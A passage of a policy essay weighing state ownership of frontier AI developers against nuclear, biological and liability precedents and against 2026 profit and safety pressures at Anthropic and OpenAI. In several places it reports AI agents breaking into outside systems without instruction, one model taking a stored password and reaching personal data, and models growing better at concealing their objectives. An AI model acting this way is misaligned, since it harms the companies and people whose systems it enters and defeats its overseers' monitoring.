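Only the government can lawfully buy a nuclear weapon in the United States, so state ownership deprived no civilian of a product. AI companies have millions of civilian customers, whom a state owner would have to either serve or cut off. The Pentagon is a small customer for AI. Its 2025 contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI were worth up to $200 million each, according to Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. For Anthropic, the full amount would be 0.6% of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

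A defender could reply that the government might keep only the most dangerous models for itself and let the public use the rest. The Atomic Energy Commission did something similar when it distributed small amounts of fissionable material for research and medicine. The government would need a way to tell which models are too dangerous. A country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, whereas AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the strategic value of AI increases by degrees.

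The law could still set a threshold. According to Ackerman, Anthropic has drafted a bill under which regulators would block models that risk killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. A threshold for blocking a release does not excuse smaller harms, so Ackerman is unfair to call this permission to kill 50 people. The greater difficulty is predicting before release whether a model will cross the threshold.

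Unlike plutonium, an AI model can be copied, so a thief could take a government-owned model and leave the original in place. Leicht expects today's most dangerous capabilities to reach openly available models on consumer hardware unless somebody intervenes.

Controlling advanced computer chips could limit the spread of AI as controlling fissionable material limits the spread of nuclear weapons, because the chips are hard to make and come from a concentrated supply chain. Several proposals in Hatz's review would control access to them. This could slow the training of new frontier models, but running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. A government can restrict chip sales without owning any AI developer. State ownership would not reliably prevent the theft of models, since Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy.

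In 1954 Congress defined an atomic weapon as a device whose "principal purpose" is to serve as a weapon or to help develop one. A model that people use mainly to write software and answer questions would not meet a similar definition. Much of the harm Gibbons fears would come from criminals misusing models that other people use harmlessly.

But this difference weakens the analogy less than it seems to. Congress also took ownership of fissionable material, which has peaceful uses, and it judged plants by whether they could produce enough for a bomb, whatever their owners intended. It could apply a similar test to a model able to guide a novice through making a deadly virus. Misuse is also not the only danger, since in the intrusions of 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. The main obstacle is that customers are often paying for the same capability that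 makes a model dangerous. A model that can find software flaws for an attacker can also find them for a company trying to fix them. Civilians would lose a great deal if Congress withdrew the best AI models now, whereas they gave up very little when it took the plutonium in 1946.

Factories for nuclear material are hard to hide, and instruments can detect a test explosion from thousands of kilometres away. The critics in Hatz's review point out that AI is digital and difficult to detect. A defender of the comparison can answer that training a frontier model takes a very large data centre, which satellites can see. But an outside observer cannot easily tell whether the data centre's chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Kierans and colleagues warn that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight.

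That is a good argument for putting government inspectors inside the companies, which a law could do without changing who owns them. Inspectors might still miss things. Daalder recounts that Anthropic learned its models had attacked real companies only after OpenAI disclosed a similar breach and Anthropic checked its own logs. A state owner would inherit the same monitoring systems and have to improve them.

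The US government paid for the atomic bomb and directed its development. Poneman (2024) notes in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that AI's main developers, investors and intellectual property are private. The Trump administration's Genesis Mission, a federal AI programme that invites comparison with the Manhattan Project, relies on technology companies' resources. A commentator in the South China Morning Post concluded that America had gone from "sovereign owner to a mere tenant".

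A defender of the comparison can reasonably say that a technology is no less dangerous because private investors paid for it. Congress took the same view when it claimed ownership of any fissionable material that private researchers might later produce. But the government can't keep engineers the way it keeps plutonium, because they can resign after a takeover. Contracts like those at Hanford would reduce this problem by leaving the engineers with their existing employer, though the government would still depend on a private company to understand the models it had taken over.

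The nuclear record also gives little reason to expect that national ownership would stop countries racing to build more powerful AI. The American and Soviet governments both owned their weapons and still built tens of thousands of them. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected it, seeing it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to one of the works Hatz reviews. Daalder suggests that the European Union should buy Anthropic, an idea he admits sounds outlandish. That would give the company an owner with a stronger record of regulation, but its American and Chinese competitors would remain outside Europe's control.

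### Nuclear power and biological research as closer comparisons

Civil nuclear power is a better guide to the liability problem than nuclear weapons are. A power station sells something useful to the public, but an accident could cost more than its owner can pay. Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries they examine. They add that a nuclear operator remains liable for harm caused by intruders if its security was inadequate. Under the same rule, an AI developer that guarded its models carelessly would be liable for harm a thief caused with them.

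The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reported that Altman has suggested an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants. The commission licenses reactors under the same system whether their owners are public or private. Private companies own most American reactors, but the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority operates several. In France, the state owns the company that runs the reactors. Nuclear power therefore provides a model for licensing AI developers, but no general reason to nationalise them.

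Biological research is a closer comparison than nuclear weapons for how dangerous AI capabilities spread. A virus can copy itself, a dangerous experiment can take place in an ordinary-looking laboratory, and the same techniques can help make a vaccine or a weapon. Universities and private companies do much of the research. The United States forbids anyone to hold a pathogen for use as a weapon, but it lets private laboratories study very dangerous ones if they register and accept inspections.

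The rule for smallpox is much stricter. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may hold the live virus, and both are state-owned. Governments concentrated the remaining stocks there after a medical photographer died in a 1978 outbreak linked to a university laboratory in Birmingham, England.

Under an equivalent rule for AI, the state would take custody of any model too dangerous for a company to hold, but the developer would stay private. This would be much narrower than nationalising the developer. It would also be harder to enforce than the smallpox rule, because a competitor could train another model with the same abilities without obtaining the original.

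## Who pays for harm when the state is the owner

The US government could pay almost any court judgment against it, but the law exempts it from many of the claims that a catastrophe would produce. The fourth premise, that the state can bear the liability, is therefore largely false as a claim about the government's legal duties, even though the government has the money. When its own programmes caused disasters, the United States usually won in court, and victims waited years for Congress to compensate them for part of their losses. Victims of the Fukushima accident in Japan did better, mainly because the company stayed liable after the state took control.

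### Having the money and owing it

In the earlier example of a $10 trillion disaster, victims collected $100 billion and the liability gap was $3.9 trillion. A government that took over the company could close this gap by paying the victims, or by changing the law so that nobody owed them anything. In the second case, they would lose even the $100 billion.

The second outcome is a serious possibility because of sovereign immunity, the rule that a state cannot be sued unless it consents. Until 1946, someone injured by a careless federal employee generally had to persuade Congress to pass a private bill, a law that pays a particular claimant. The U.S. Supreme Court later noted that members introduced about 2,000 such bills in the Congress of 1939 and 1940, and that 315 passed, for a total of $826,000.

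The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 generally lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence. A claimant can recover if a private employer would be liable under the law of the state where the negligence occurred. Contino and Kuersten (2023), in *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*, put payments under the act at about $525 million in the 2022 financial year. The money comes from a permanent fund, so Congress doesn't have to vote on each successful claim. In one case, men wrongly imprisoned after FBI misconduct won more than $100 million.

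The act therefore works for many ordinary injuries, but it has more than a dozen exceptions. The most important here covers discretionary functions, meaning decisions that involve policy judgment. The government pays if an army driver carelessly hits a pedestrian, but probably not if the accident happened because officials decided that better brakes for army lorries would cost too much. This holds even if the decision was a bad one, because the exception applies "whether or not the discretion involved be abused".

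### The Texas City explosion

After the Second World War, the United States was responsible for feeding occupied Germany, Japan and Korea. Shipping food was impractical and fertiliser was scarce, so the government reopened disused munitions plants to make fertiliser from ammonium nitrate, an ingredient of explosives. DuPont and other companies ran the plants for a fee under the army's supervision.

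The army's plan specified a waxy coating to stop the fertiliser from caking. HeinOnline's *The Explosion That Destroyed Texas City* (2025) says the coating also made it prone to spontaneous combustion, and that the bags carried no warning. In January 1947 a railway safety bureau wrote to the army about a fire in a boxcar of the fertiliser and suggested bagging it at a lower temperature. Officers at two plants advised against the lower temperature because it would have greatly raised costs or cut production.

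On 16 April 1947 smoke rose from the hold of the *Grandcamp*, a French ship loading ammonium nitrate fertiliser at Texas City. The ship exploded about an hour later, and a second ship carrying fertiliser exploded the next day. The disaster killed 581 people and injured 3,500, according to US Deadly Events' *1947 — April 16-17, Grandcamp Ammonium Nitrate Explos./Fire, Texas City, TX*.

About 300 claims followed, totalling $200 million. In the test case, over the death of Henry Dalehite, a trial judge found the government negligent and awarded $75,000. The Supreme Court ruled 4–3 against the family in *Dalehite v. United States* (1953). The majority held that the government was not liable even if the trial judge's findings of negligence were correct. Officials had chosen the coating, the bagging temperature and the labels as part of a plan that weighed risks against practicality, and the exception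 also protected subordinates who followed the plan.

The Court also refused to hold the government strictly liable, because the Tort Claims Act requires a negligent or wrongful act.

Congress paid the victims anyway, eight years after the explosion. In *Public Law 378* (1955) it accepted a "compassionate responsibility" for the losses, a moral obligation that left the Court's ruling intact. It capped payment at $25,000 for each death, injury or property claim, a third of what the trial judge had awarded for a death in the test case. The army had to subtract any insurance payment except life insurance and, with a few exceptions, could consider only claims already in a lawsuit by April 1950. Anyone who took the money gave up all other claims against the government.

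In the end, 1,394 people received $17 million, or about $12,200 each. That was 8.5% of the $200 million claimed, though claimants often ask for more than they can prove. Congress amended the scheme in *Public Law 86-381* (1959) to provide further relief. In 1974, it passed an act *For the relief of Mrs. Rita Petermann Brown*, who received $12,500 27 years after the explosion.

A small private manufacturer might have gone bankrupt and paid less than Congress did. But the Texas City victims had to rely on Congress's sympathy, so the disaster is weak evidence that state ownership guarantees compensation.

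### Fallout from weapons tests

Nuclear weapons are the precedent in the fourth premise, and people harmed by testing them waited even longer. The government exploded 100 atomic weapons at or above ground level in Nevada between 1951 and 1962. Nearly 1,200 people later sued over some 500 deaths and injuries that they blamed on the fallout. In 1984 the trial judge ruled for the claimants in nine of 24 representative claims. He found that officials had monitored radiation poorly and told the public too little. For example, they had decided not to test milk to avoid alarming people.

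In *Allen v. United States* (1987), an appeals court reversed all nine awards. Judge Logan accepted that the government could probably have planned better, but held that the exception protected such planning. The claimants had not shown that anyone at the test site broke a specific instruction. Judge McKay agreed with the result because of Supreme Court precedent, but called the Tort Claims Act "largely a false promise in all but 'fender benders'" and perhaps some medical cases.

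Before the trial, a federal task force concluded that fallout had probably caused a small number of deaths or illnesses, and that the government should accept responsibility for them. The White House promptly disbanded the task force, according to the journalist Susan Stranaham.

Congress set up a compensation scheme in 1990, 39 years after the first nuclear test in Nevada. It pays a fixed sum to people with certain diseases who were in a listed place at a listed time. Claimants need not prove causation, according to the Justice Department's explanation quoted by Silversmith. This is a great advantage over a lawsuit, since nobody can show that a particular cancer came from fallout rather than chance. But someone who lived just outside a listed county gets nothing, and the scheme deducts any money a claimant has received from a lawsuit. People in New Mexico, where the first atomic bomb exploded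 in 1945, could not claim for living downwind of it until 2025.

The scheme also closed when its legal authority expired in June 2024, and Congress did not renew it until July 2025. Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025) reported that opponents had objected to the cost of an earlier expansion, which the Congressional Budget Office put at $147.1 billion over ten years. The office estimated that the compensation measures in the 2025 bill would cost $49.5 billion.

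The 2025 law raised the payment for people exposed to fallout to $100,000, from $50,000 for most of them. It also covered people who had lived near radioactive waste from the bomb programme in parts of Alaska, Kentucky, Missouri and Tennessee. By the end of that year, the Department of Justice had received 4,620 claims from this new group, approved 482 and denied none, according to its *Awards to Date 12/31/2025* (2025). More than 23,000 had arrived by August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026).

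Since 1990 the scheme has awarded over $3.3 billion to just under 52,000 claimants, an average of about $64,000 each. It will expire again on 31 December 2027 unless Congress renews it. A bipartisan bill would keep it open for another 15 years and add communities that the 2025 law left out (Exchange Monitor, *House bill would broaden RECA eligibility, raise compensation and extend program*, 2026). Victims with a court judgment would not have depended on Congress's budget in this way.

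### The promises to weapons contractors

Some victims of the tests tried to avoid sovereign immunity by suing the private organisations that had helped to run them, including the University of California and Sandia Corporation. The government had agreed to reimburse these contractors for any liability and legal costs arising from the weapons programme. An indemnity like this can greatly help victims, because they can sue a private defendant in the ordinary way and the Treasury pays.

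Congress removed that advantage in 1984. It made the United States the only defendant in such cases, even where victims had already sued a contractor, which brought the claims under the Tort Claims Act. Judge Anderson (1987), in *In re Consolidated United States Atmospheric Testing Litigation*, upheld the change and the dismissal of the suits. Besides the exception for policy decisions, the courts relied on exceptions for combat activities and for claims arising abroad, and on a rule that stops soldiers from suing over injuries connected with their service. The court rejected the victims' argument that Congress had taken their property without compensation, because nobody has a vested right in a tort claim until a final judgment.

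Indemnities have worked better for victims where Congress still let them sue the contractors. The Environmental Law Reporter's *McKay v. United States* (1983) records a ruling that the government and two contractors could be liable for contaminating land near Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado. Other neighbours sued the contractors in 1990 and settled in 2016 for $375 million, which the contractors could recover from the government. The case took 26 years, but the neighbours did not have to persuade Congress to pay them.

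A 1958 law lets federal agencies promise similar protection to other contractors doing unusually hazardous work for national defence. If the government hired a frontier developer to run a dangerous model, it could indemnify the company without buying it. Victims might well be better off than under state ownership, since they could sue a private company and collect from the Treasury. But indemnity creates moral hazard, because the company would have less financial reason to prevent harm.

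### Britain keeps its reactors

Britain kept its nuclear power stations in state ownership in 1989 mainly because of liability, which had little to do with why the United States owned its nuclear bombs. Margaret Thatcher's government was preparing to sell the state-owned electricity industry in England and Wales, including the reactors, but investors worried about the cost of dismantling the reactors and dealing with their spent fuel. These costs would fall due over many decades, and nobody could estimate them reliably.

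The government withdrew the oldest reactors from the sale in July and the rest in November. John Wakeham, the energy secretary, told Parliament that the industry was asking for unprecedented guarantees and that he was not willing to underwrite the private sector in this way. The reactors in England and Wales went to a new state company, Nuclear Electric.

Electricity customers paid much of the bill through a levy that added about 10% to the price of power and raised more than £1 billion a year. Nuclear Electric spent a large part of the money on building a new reactor instead of saving it to dismantle old ones. The state already owned the industry, so there were no private shareholders to compensate. There were also no victims, because there had been no accident. If there had been one, the law would have capped the operator's liability at £20 million.

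In 1996 the government sold the newer reactors after all, as British Energy, for about £2 billion. Electricity prices then fell, and the company nearly collapsed in 2002. The government lent it hundreds of millions of pounds, and a restructuring completed in 2005 left the old shareholders with 2.5% of the company. The company contributed to a fund for dismantling the reactors and handling much of their spent fuel, and the state agreed to cover any shortfall. Taxpayers therefore carried much of the same liability whether the state or private investors owned the reactors.

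This is the best historical support for the refusal argument. But the British costs were almost certain to arise, and they would have come out of the company's profits for as long as it operated. Limited liability protects investors far better against an unlikely catastrophe that bankrupts the company than against costs like these. A frontier developer's closest equivalents to the British costs are claims it can afford to pay, such as those over copyright.

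### Japan takes control of Tokyo Electric Power

Japan comes closer to the situation Karp described, because its law makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable for accidents regardless of fault and without limit. The operator also had to arrange ¥120 billion of insurance or other security for each large site. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Tokyo Electric Power's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. The law exempts an operator from liability when an exceptionally grave natural disaster causes the damage, but the government decided the exemption did not apply.

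Tokyo Electric could not have compensated the victims of the Fukushima nuclear accident on its own, so Japan's parliament created a public fund that draws on government bonds to give the company the money. Tokyo Electric and Japan's other nuclear operators repay the fund over decades, largely from their customers' electricity bills, while taxpayers pay the interest. In July 2012 the fund also bought ¥1 trillion of new shares in Tokyo Electric, about $13 billion at the time, which gave it just over half of the votes.

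In December 2023 the government estimated the total cost of the disaster at ¥23.4 trillion. Compensation accounted for ¥9.2 trillion, more than 75 times the security required for the site, and most of the rest was for dismantling the plant and cleaning up contaminated land.

Tokyo Electric's existing shareholders kept their shares, but the price had fallen by more than 90% and the company stopped paying dividends. Banks kept their claims and lent the company more money. Critics argued that the company should have gone through bankruptcy, so that shareholders and lenders bore more of the cost before the public did.

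Fukushima victims received far more than those at Texas City or downwind of the Nevada tests. Evacuees could claim ¥100,000 a month for distress, in addition to compensation for lost income and property. But Tepco still resisted larger payments while under state control. About 15,000 residents of the town of Namie asked for more, and an official mediation centre proposed an increase. Tepco repeatedly refused, and the mediation ended without a settlement in 2018.

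Public ownership contributed little to the compensation. Tokyo Electric received its first money from the fund in November 2011, eight months before the fund took control, and the victims' right to be paid came from the liability law. The money from the new shares helped keep the company solvent so it could keep supplying electricity and dismantling the plant. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court held that the state did not owe evacuees damages for failing to make the company build better tsunami defences.

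### What a takeover would do to claims against an AI developer

If the US government bought a frontier developer's shares, the company would keep its debts and its victims could still sue it. But the government would have limited liability like any other shareholder, so it would not have to pay what the company could not. The government could also buy the business and leave the debts behind. In the rescue of General Motors in 2009, people already injured by the company's cars had to claim against what was left of the bankrupt company.

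Congress could instead turn the developer into a federal agency. The Treasury would then pay any judgment victims won, but the Tort Claims Act would bar many of the claims they might bring. The table compares their position after this change, using the limits on damages and juries from *Federal Tort Claims Act*.

| Claim or right | Against a private developer | Against a federal agency |
|---|---|---|
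| Careless decision on safety policy | Possible | Barred |
| Strict liability | Possible if courts or legislatures extend it to AI | Barred |
| Punitive damages | Possible for malice or recklessness | Barred |
| Jury trial | Usually available | Not available |
| Injury suffered abroad | Possible but legally uncertain | Barred |

Suppose the government had owned OpenAI when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If managers had decided to monitor the agents lightly to finish a test sooner, a court would probably treat that as a policy decision protected by the discretionary function exception. Hugging Face would have a much better claim if the rules had required engineers to disconnect the agents from the internet and an engineer had forgotten. The Supreme Court confirmed in a 1988 case about a polio vaccine that the exception does not apply when officials break a specific,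 mandatory rule. A state laboratory could therefore reduce its liability by keeping its safety rules vague, although specific rules would probably prevent more accidents.

Weil's proposal to charge developers for near misses would not work against a federal agency, because it relies on punitive damages and on juries to estimate the risk, and the Federal Tort Claims Act allows neither. The agency's employees would also be personally immune from most tort claims over their work, even where an exception in the Act prevented the victim from recovering anything from the government.

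Congress could change this by consenting to more lawsuits. A statute already lets people sue the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that the exception for policy decisions does not protect the Authority, and that it can be as liable as a private company when it acts like one. Supporters of nationalisation who care about compensation should want the same rule for a state AI company, but the company would then face most of the lawsuits that nationalisation was supposed to deal with.

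What happens to pending lawsuits would depend on the wording of the takeover law. The 1984 law on weapons contractors shows that Congress can redirect pending tort claims to the government, where they may fail. Judge Anderson distinguished tort claims from contractual rights, which the constitution protects as property. A business that holds one of Anthropic's uncapped indemnities would therefore be in a stronger position than a stranger injured by one of its models.

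#### Victims abroad

Victims in other countries would lose the most if an AI company became a federal agency. The Code of Federal Regulations confirms that the Tort Claims Act does not cover claims arising in a foreign country. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that this exclusion applies to any injury suffered abroad, even if the mistake that caused it was made in the United States. Tran's hypothetical patients in South-East Asia, misled by a chatbot built on an American model, would have an uncertain claim against a private developer and none under the act against an American agency. A court in their own country might hear the case if it regarded the chatbot as a commercial activity, but the patients could still struggle to collect the money from the US government.

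Compensation in the Marshall Islands shows what such victims might receive instead. In 1954, when the United States administered the islands, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test reached Rongelap. Ten years later Congress authorised $950,000 for 82 inhabitants or their survivors, about $11,600 each before legal fees. A 1986 settlement created a $150 million fund for the islands and ended the islanders' claims in American courts. A tribunal set up under the settlement awarded more than $2 billion, most of which has never been paid.

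Americans could have a similar problem if a foreign government owned the developer. Keitner (2025), in *Statutory Copy-Pasting and Sovereign Immunity*, explains that Congress copied the exception for policy decisions into the law on suing foreign states in American courts. She argues for removing it from that law because the reasons for protecting the US government from its own courts do not apply to other countries. If the European Union bought Anthropic, as Daalder suggested, some Americans harmed by its models might face the same defence.

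#### Losses too large for a government

The US government collects about $5 trillion a year, so full compensation for the $10 trillion disaster would take two years of revenue, or about $77,000 per household. The government could borrow to spread the cost over several decades, which no insurer or company could do on that scale. This ability to spread the cost is the best reason to involve the state, and it works well when most of the country is unharmed and can compensate the rest.

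Government compensation works much less well for the disaster Karp described. If "10% of the world" means a tenth of its people, it is about 800 million. Paying $100,000 for each of them, the amount now available to a fallout victim's family, would cost $80 trillion, or 16 years of federal revenue. Most of the dead would be foreigners, and the United States would not legally owe their families anything. The disaster would probably also shrink the tax base. The government could create the money, but that would mostly raise prices if the factories, farms and workers were gone.

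### Would companies want nationalisation to escape lawsuits?

Karp suspected that frontier developers want the state to own them because otherwise his clients will sue. Il Foglio took him to mean liabilities such as those for copyright infringement. Whether nationalisation would help depends on the kind of claim. It would help least with the claims Karp emphasised, because his clients have contracts with the developers or with companies that resell their models, and the government can generally be sued for breaking a contract.

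Nationalisation could make future copyright infringement much cheaper for an AI developer, though it would not erase what the developer already owes for past copying. US federal law lets copyright owners sue for infringement by the government or a corporation it controls, but they can recover only their actual loss or the statutory minimum of $750 per work, and they cannot get a court order to stop the copying. For 500,000 works, the minimum comes to $375 million, while a private company could owe up to $75 billion.

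If Congress turned the developer into an agency, the largest benefit would be protection from claims by strangers injured in a catastrophe. But the shareholders need that protection least, because they already have limited liability, and in a takeover they would give up their shares for whatever the state had to pay them. The managers would gain personal immunity from most lawsuits but lose control of the company, and they could still be prosecuted for any crimes.

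Developers therefore have good reasons to want the government to limit their liability or pay it for them, and Karp is right to be suspicious when they ask for regulation that would do so. They have much less reason to want the government to own them. The government paid the weapons contractors' legal costs and Congress removed them from the lawsuits, so they got everything Karp thinks the AI companies want without giving up their independence.

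## How profit conflicts with safety in private AI companies

A frontier developer can profit from releasing a model too early, because most of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. This conflict is the main support for the fifth premise, that a state owner would put safety before profit. But OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models in 2026. Some unsafe decisions also come from mistakes or fear of competitors, and a new owner would not necessarily remove either cause.

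### Profit, error and competition

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a model ready to sell. Three more months of testing would cost it $5 billion in profit and reduce the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, preventing $10 billion of expected harm. Because of limited liability, shareholders would bear only $1 billion of that harm (0.1% of the company's value) and other people would bear $9 billion. A company that served only its shareholders would release the model now. Profit conflicts with safety because the company would bear only part of the harm that a delay prevents.

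Profit and safety may not conflict when the company can afford to pay for an accident. If the model could do at most $50 billion of damage and testing cut the chance of that by 20 percentage points, the delay would again prevent $10 billion of expected harm. If the law made the company pay for all the damage, the company would protect its profits by waiting.

Managers can also release an unsafe model through an honest error. If they wrongly believed that testing would cut the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe by only 0.01 percentage points, they would value the delay at $1 billion and release the model, even if they counted every victim's loss. In a simpler error, a testing partner left four of Anthropic's models connected to the internet against instructions, and the models entered outside computer systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing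 reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). One model found a stored password, gained administrator access and reached someone's personal data. Nobody stood to profit from this mistake, though a company in a hurry may check its settings less carefully.

Competition can push even an owner with no interest in profit to take risks. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, waiting prevents little harm and loses customers to the rival. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). He still favours building it, partly because holding back could leave the technology to authoritarian powers (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). A government official could make the same argument about China.

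If a state bought one developer and weighed potential victims' losses in its decisions, it would remove the conflict between profit and safety at that company. The company's engineers could still make mistakes, and its rivals would still be racing. Buying every American developer would end the race between them but not the one with China. A law requiring all companies to run the same safety tests would also ease competition at home, without changing who owns them.

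### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its precautions may let less cautious rivals improve their models faster, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. That figure overstates the revenue a delay would cost, because many customers would have kept paying for older models. But many of the largest customers can leave easily because they have no long contract, and two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*.

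An earlier draft said that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was inherent to staying at the frontier. It described safety work as "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and said the company had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and staff. The draft did not say how much goes to safety. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reported that Anthropic had separately said safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. This figure is weak evidence of whether that share is enough, because it covers only one week and some safety research needs skilled people more than chips.

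These passages are better evidence of the company's incentives than of its conduct. John Coffee, a securities lawyer at Columbia, points out in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that disclosing risks limits a company's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. Anthropic therefore had a legal reason to mention every cost of caution it could identify, including costs it intends to pay.

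The company also told investors it believes the market will reward reliable and secure AI. This is probably true of safety that protects the customer. A bank will pay more for a model that does not leak its data. It has much less reason to pay for reducing the risk to strangers, and this is the kind of safety that conflicts with profit.

The conflict is more dangerous because nobody can measure the risk well. Anthropic warned that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, so it may become harder to tell how well they follow human intentions. Managers who want to release a model can read an ambiguous test result as a sign of safety without ignoring a known danger, and $5 billion of extra profit makes them more inclined to do so.

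### The computing bills

Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion through 2045, according to a Fortune report cited in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). Earlier reports gave lower figures, probably in part because the company kept signing contracts. About 80% of the $518 billion in a September draft was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. For example, Anthropic must pay Google the difference if it uses less of Google's computing power than it promised.

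Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that five of Anthropic's largest contracts would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, so its revenue has to keep growing to pay for these contracts.

Some of Anthropic's financing also becomes more expensive if the company grows too slowly. Anthropic can borrow up to $42 billion from the chip maker Broadcom at 9% interest, but the rate rises to 13% if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions, which would add about $1.7 billion a year on the full amount. Some defaults could also make much of its lease debt due at once and restrict its use of the loan, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

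If Anthropic paused training, it could use its training chips for safety research or to serve customers, who it says want more computing power than it has. It could therefore afford a short delay. A long one would be much harder because the company is under contract to pay for the chips, and new models bring in the revenue to do so. A government that bought the company's shares would inherit the same contracts, though it could pay for unused chips out of taxes.

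### The dropped promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with safety goals that it publishes and grades itself on. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that one company's promises no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026) accepts Kaplan's logic but concludes that the industry's strongest commitment did not survive once it became a disadvantage. It notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation in the same month, but does not claim that the money caused the change.

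Kaplan attributed the change to competition, and a charity in Anthropic's position might have reasoned the same way. But profit is hard to rule out as a motive, because Anthropic's investors lose money whenever a rival overtakes it. The change most clearly shows that voluntary promises do little to bind a company.

In an earlier example, from May 2025, Anthropic released a model at its third safety level without defining the fourth in the detail it had promised. The company told Obsolete that its 2023 policy was outdated, and later added that it did define capability thresholds for the fourth level (*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*).

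### Models that the companies held back

OpenAI provides some of the best evidence that a private developer will give up revenue for safety. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in part of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, Axios reported. In September it paused training of its latest models after further unauthorised behaviour by its agents. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, over safety concerns raised by its researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

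The cost of the pauses to OpenAI is hard to estimate. It could still sell GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, so it lost only the extra sales from the newer one and some of its lead. It then raised money at a higher valuation in November. Its shareholders may even have wanted the pauses, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits and a government crackdown. The pauses therefore look more like precautions against the $50 billion accident, which the company would have to pay for, than against the $10 trillion one.

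Anthropic had commercial reasons for some of its pauses too. It told investors that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for a new model by more than a month to improve protection against theft. A criminal with a stolen model could endanger the public, but the model is also among the company's most valuable property. After its models had entered other organisations' systems, Anthropic also stopped some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, in which models learn through rewards. Carrying on at that point would have been hard to defend in court.

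On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions. The delay is more persuasive because he said that no incident had prompted it. It may extend the delay in the prospectus. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

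Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The price was already recovering from a slump, so the rise is weak evidence that shareholders welcomed the delay. But the rise does make it hard to argue that the stock market forces a developer to hurry.

Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and planned to move more than 100 others. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He thinks self-regulation is inadequate because one company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone, and he wants a law that lets regulators block dangerous training runs and releases. He also says that regulation should not exempt companies from civil liability,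 which counts against Karp's suspicion that AI companies want rules to escape lawsuits.

Anthropic may have made its largest sacrifice when it delayed the release of Mythos because of the model's hacking ability. It then limited initial access to people who defend computer systems. Amodei said this had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker*.

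Critics of Anthropic point out that it released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. The company replied that the call was mainly about future models that could fully automate AI research. This is consistent with Amodei's proposal, but that interpretation also let Anthropic respond to OpenAI's latest model on time. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published by thezvi, concludes that the company sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term disadvantage and sometimes does not. The record of 2026 supports that conclusion better than the view that profit always comes first.

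### What outsiders can check

The public can see that OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but cannot tell whether safety was the only reason. A pause in training is even harder to confirm, because a data centre that stops training models can still serve customers. The companies also decide when to disclose their failures. Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it.

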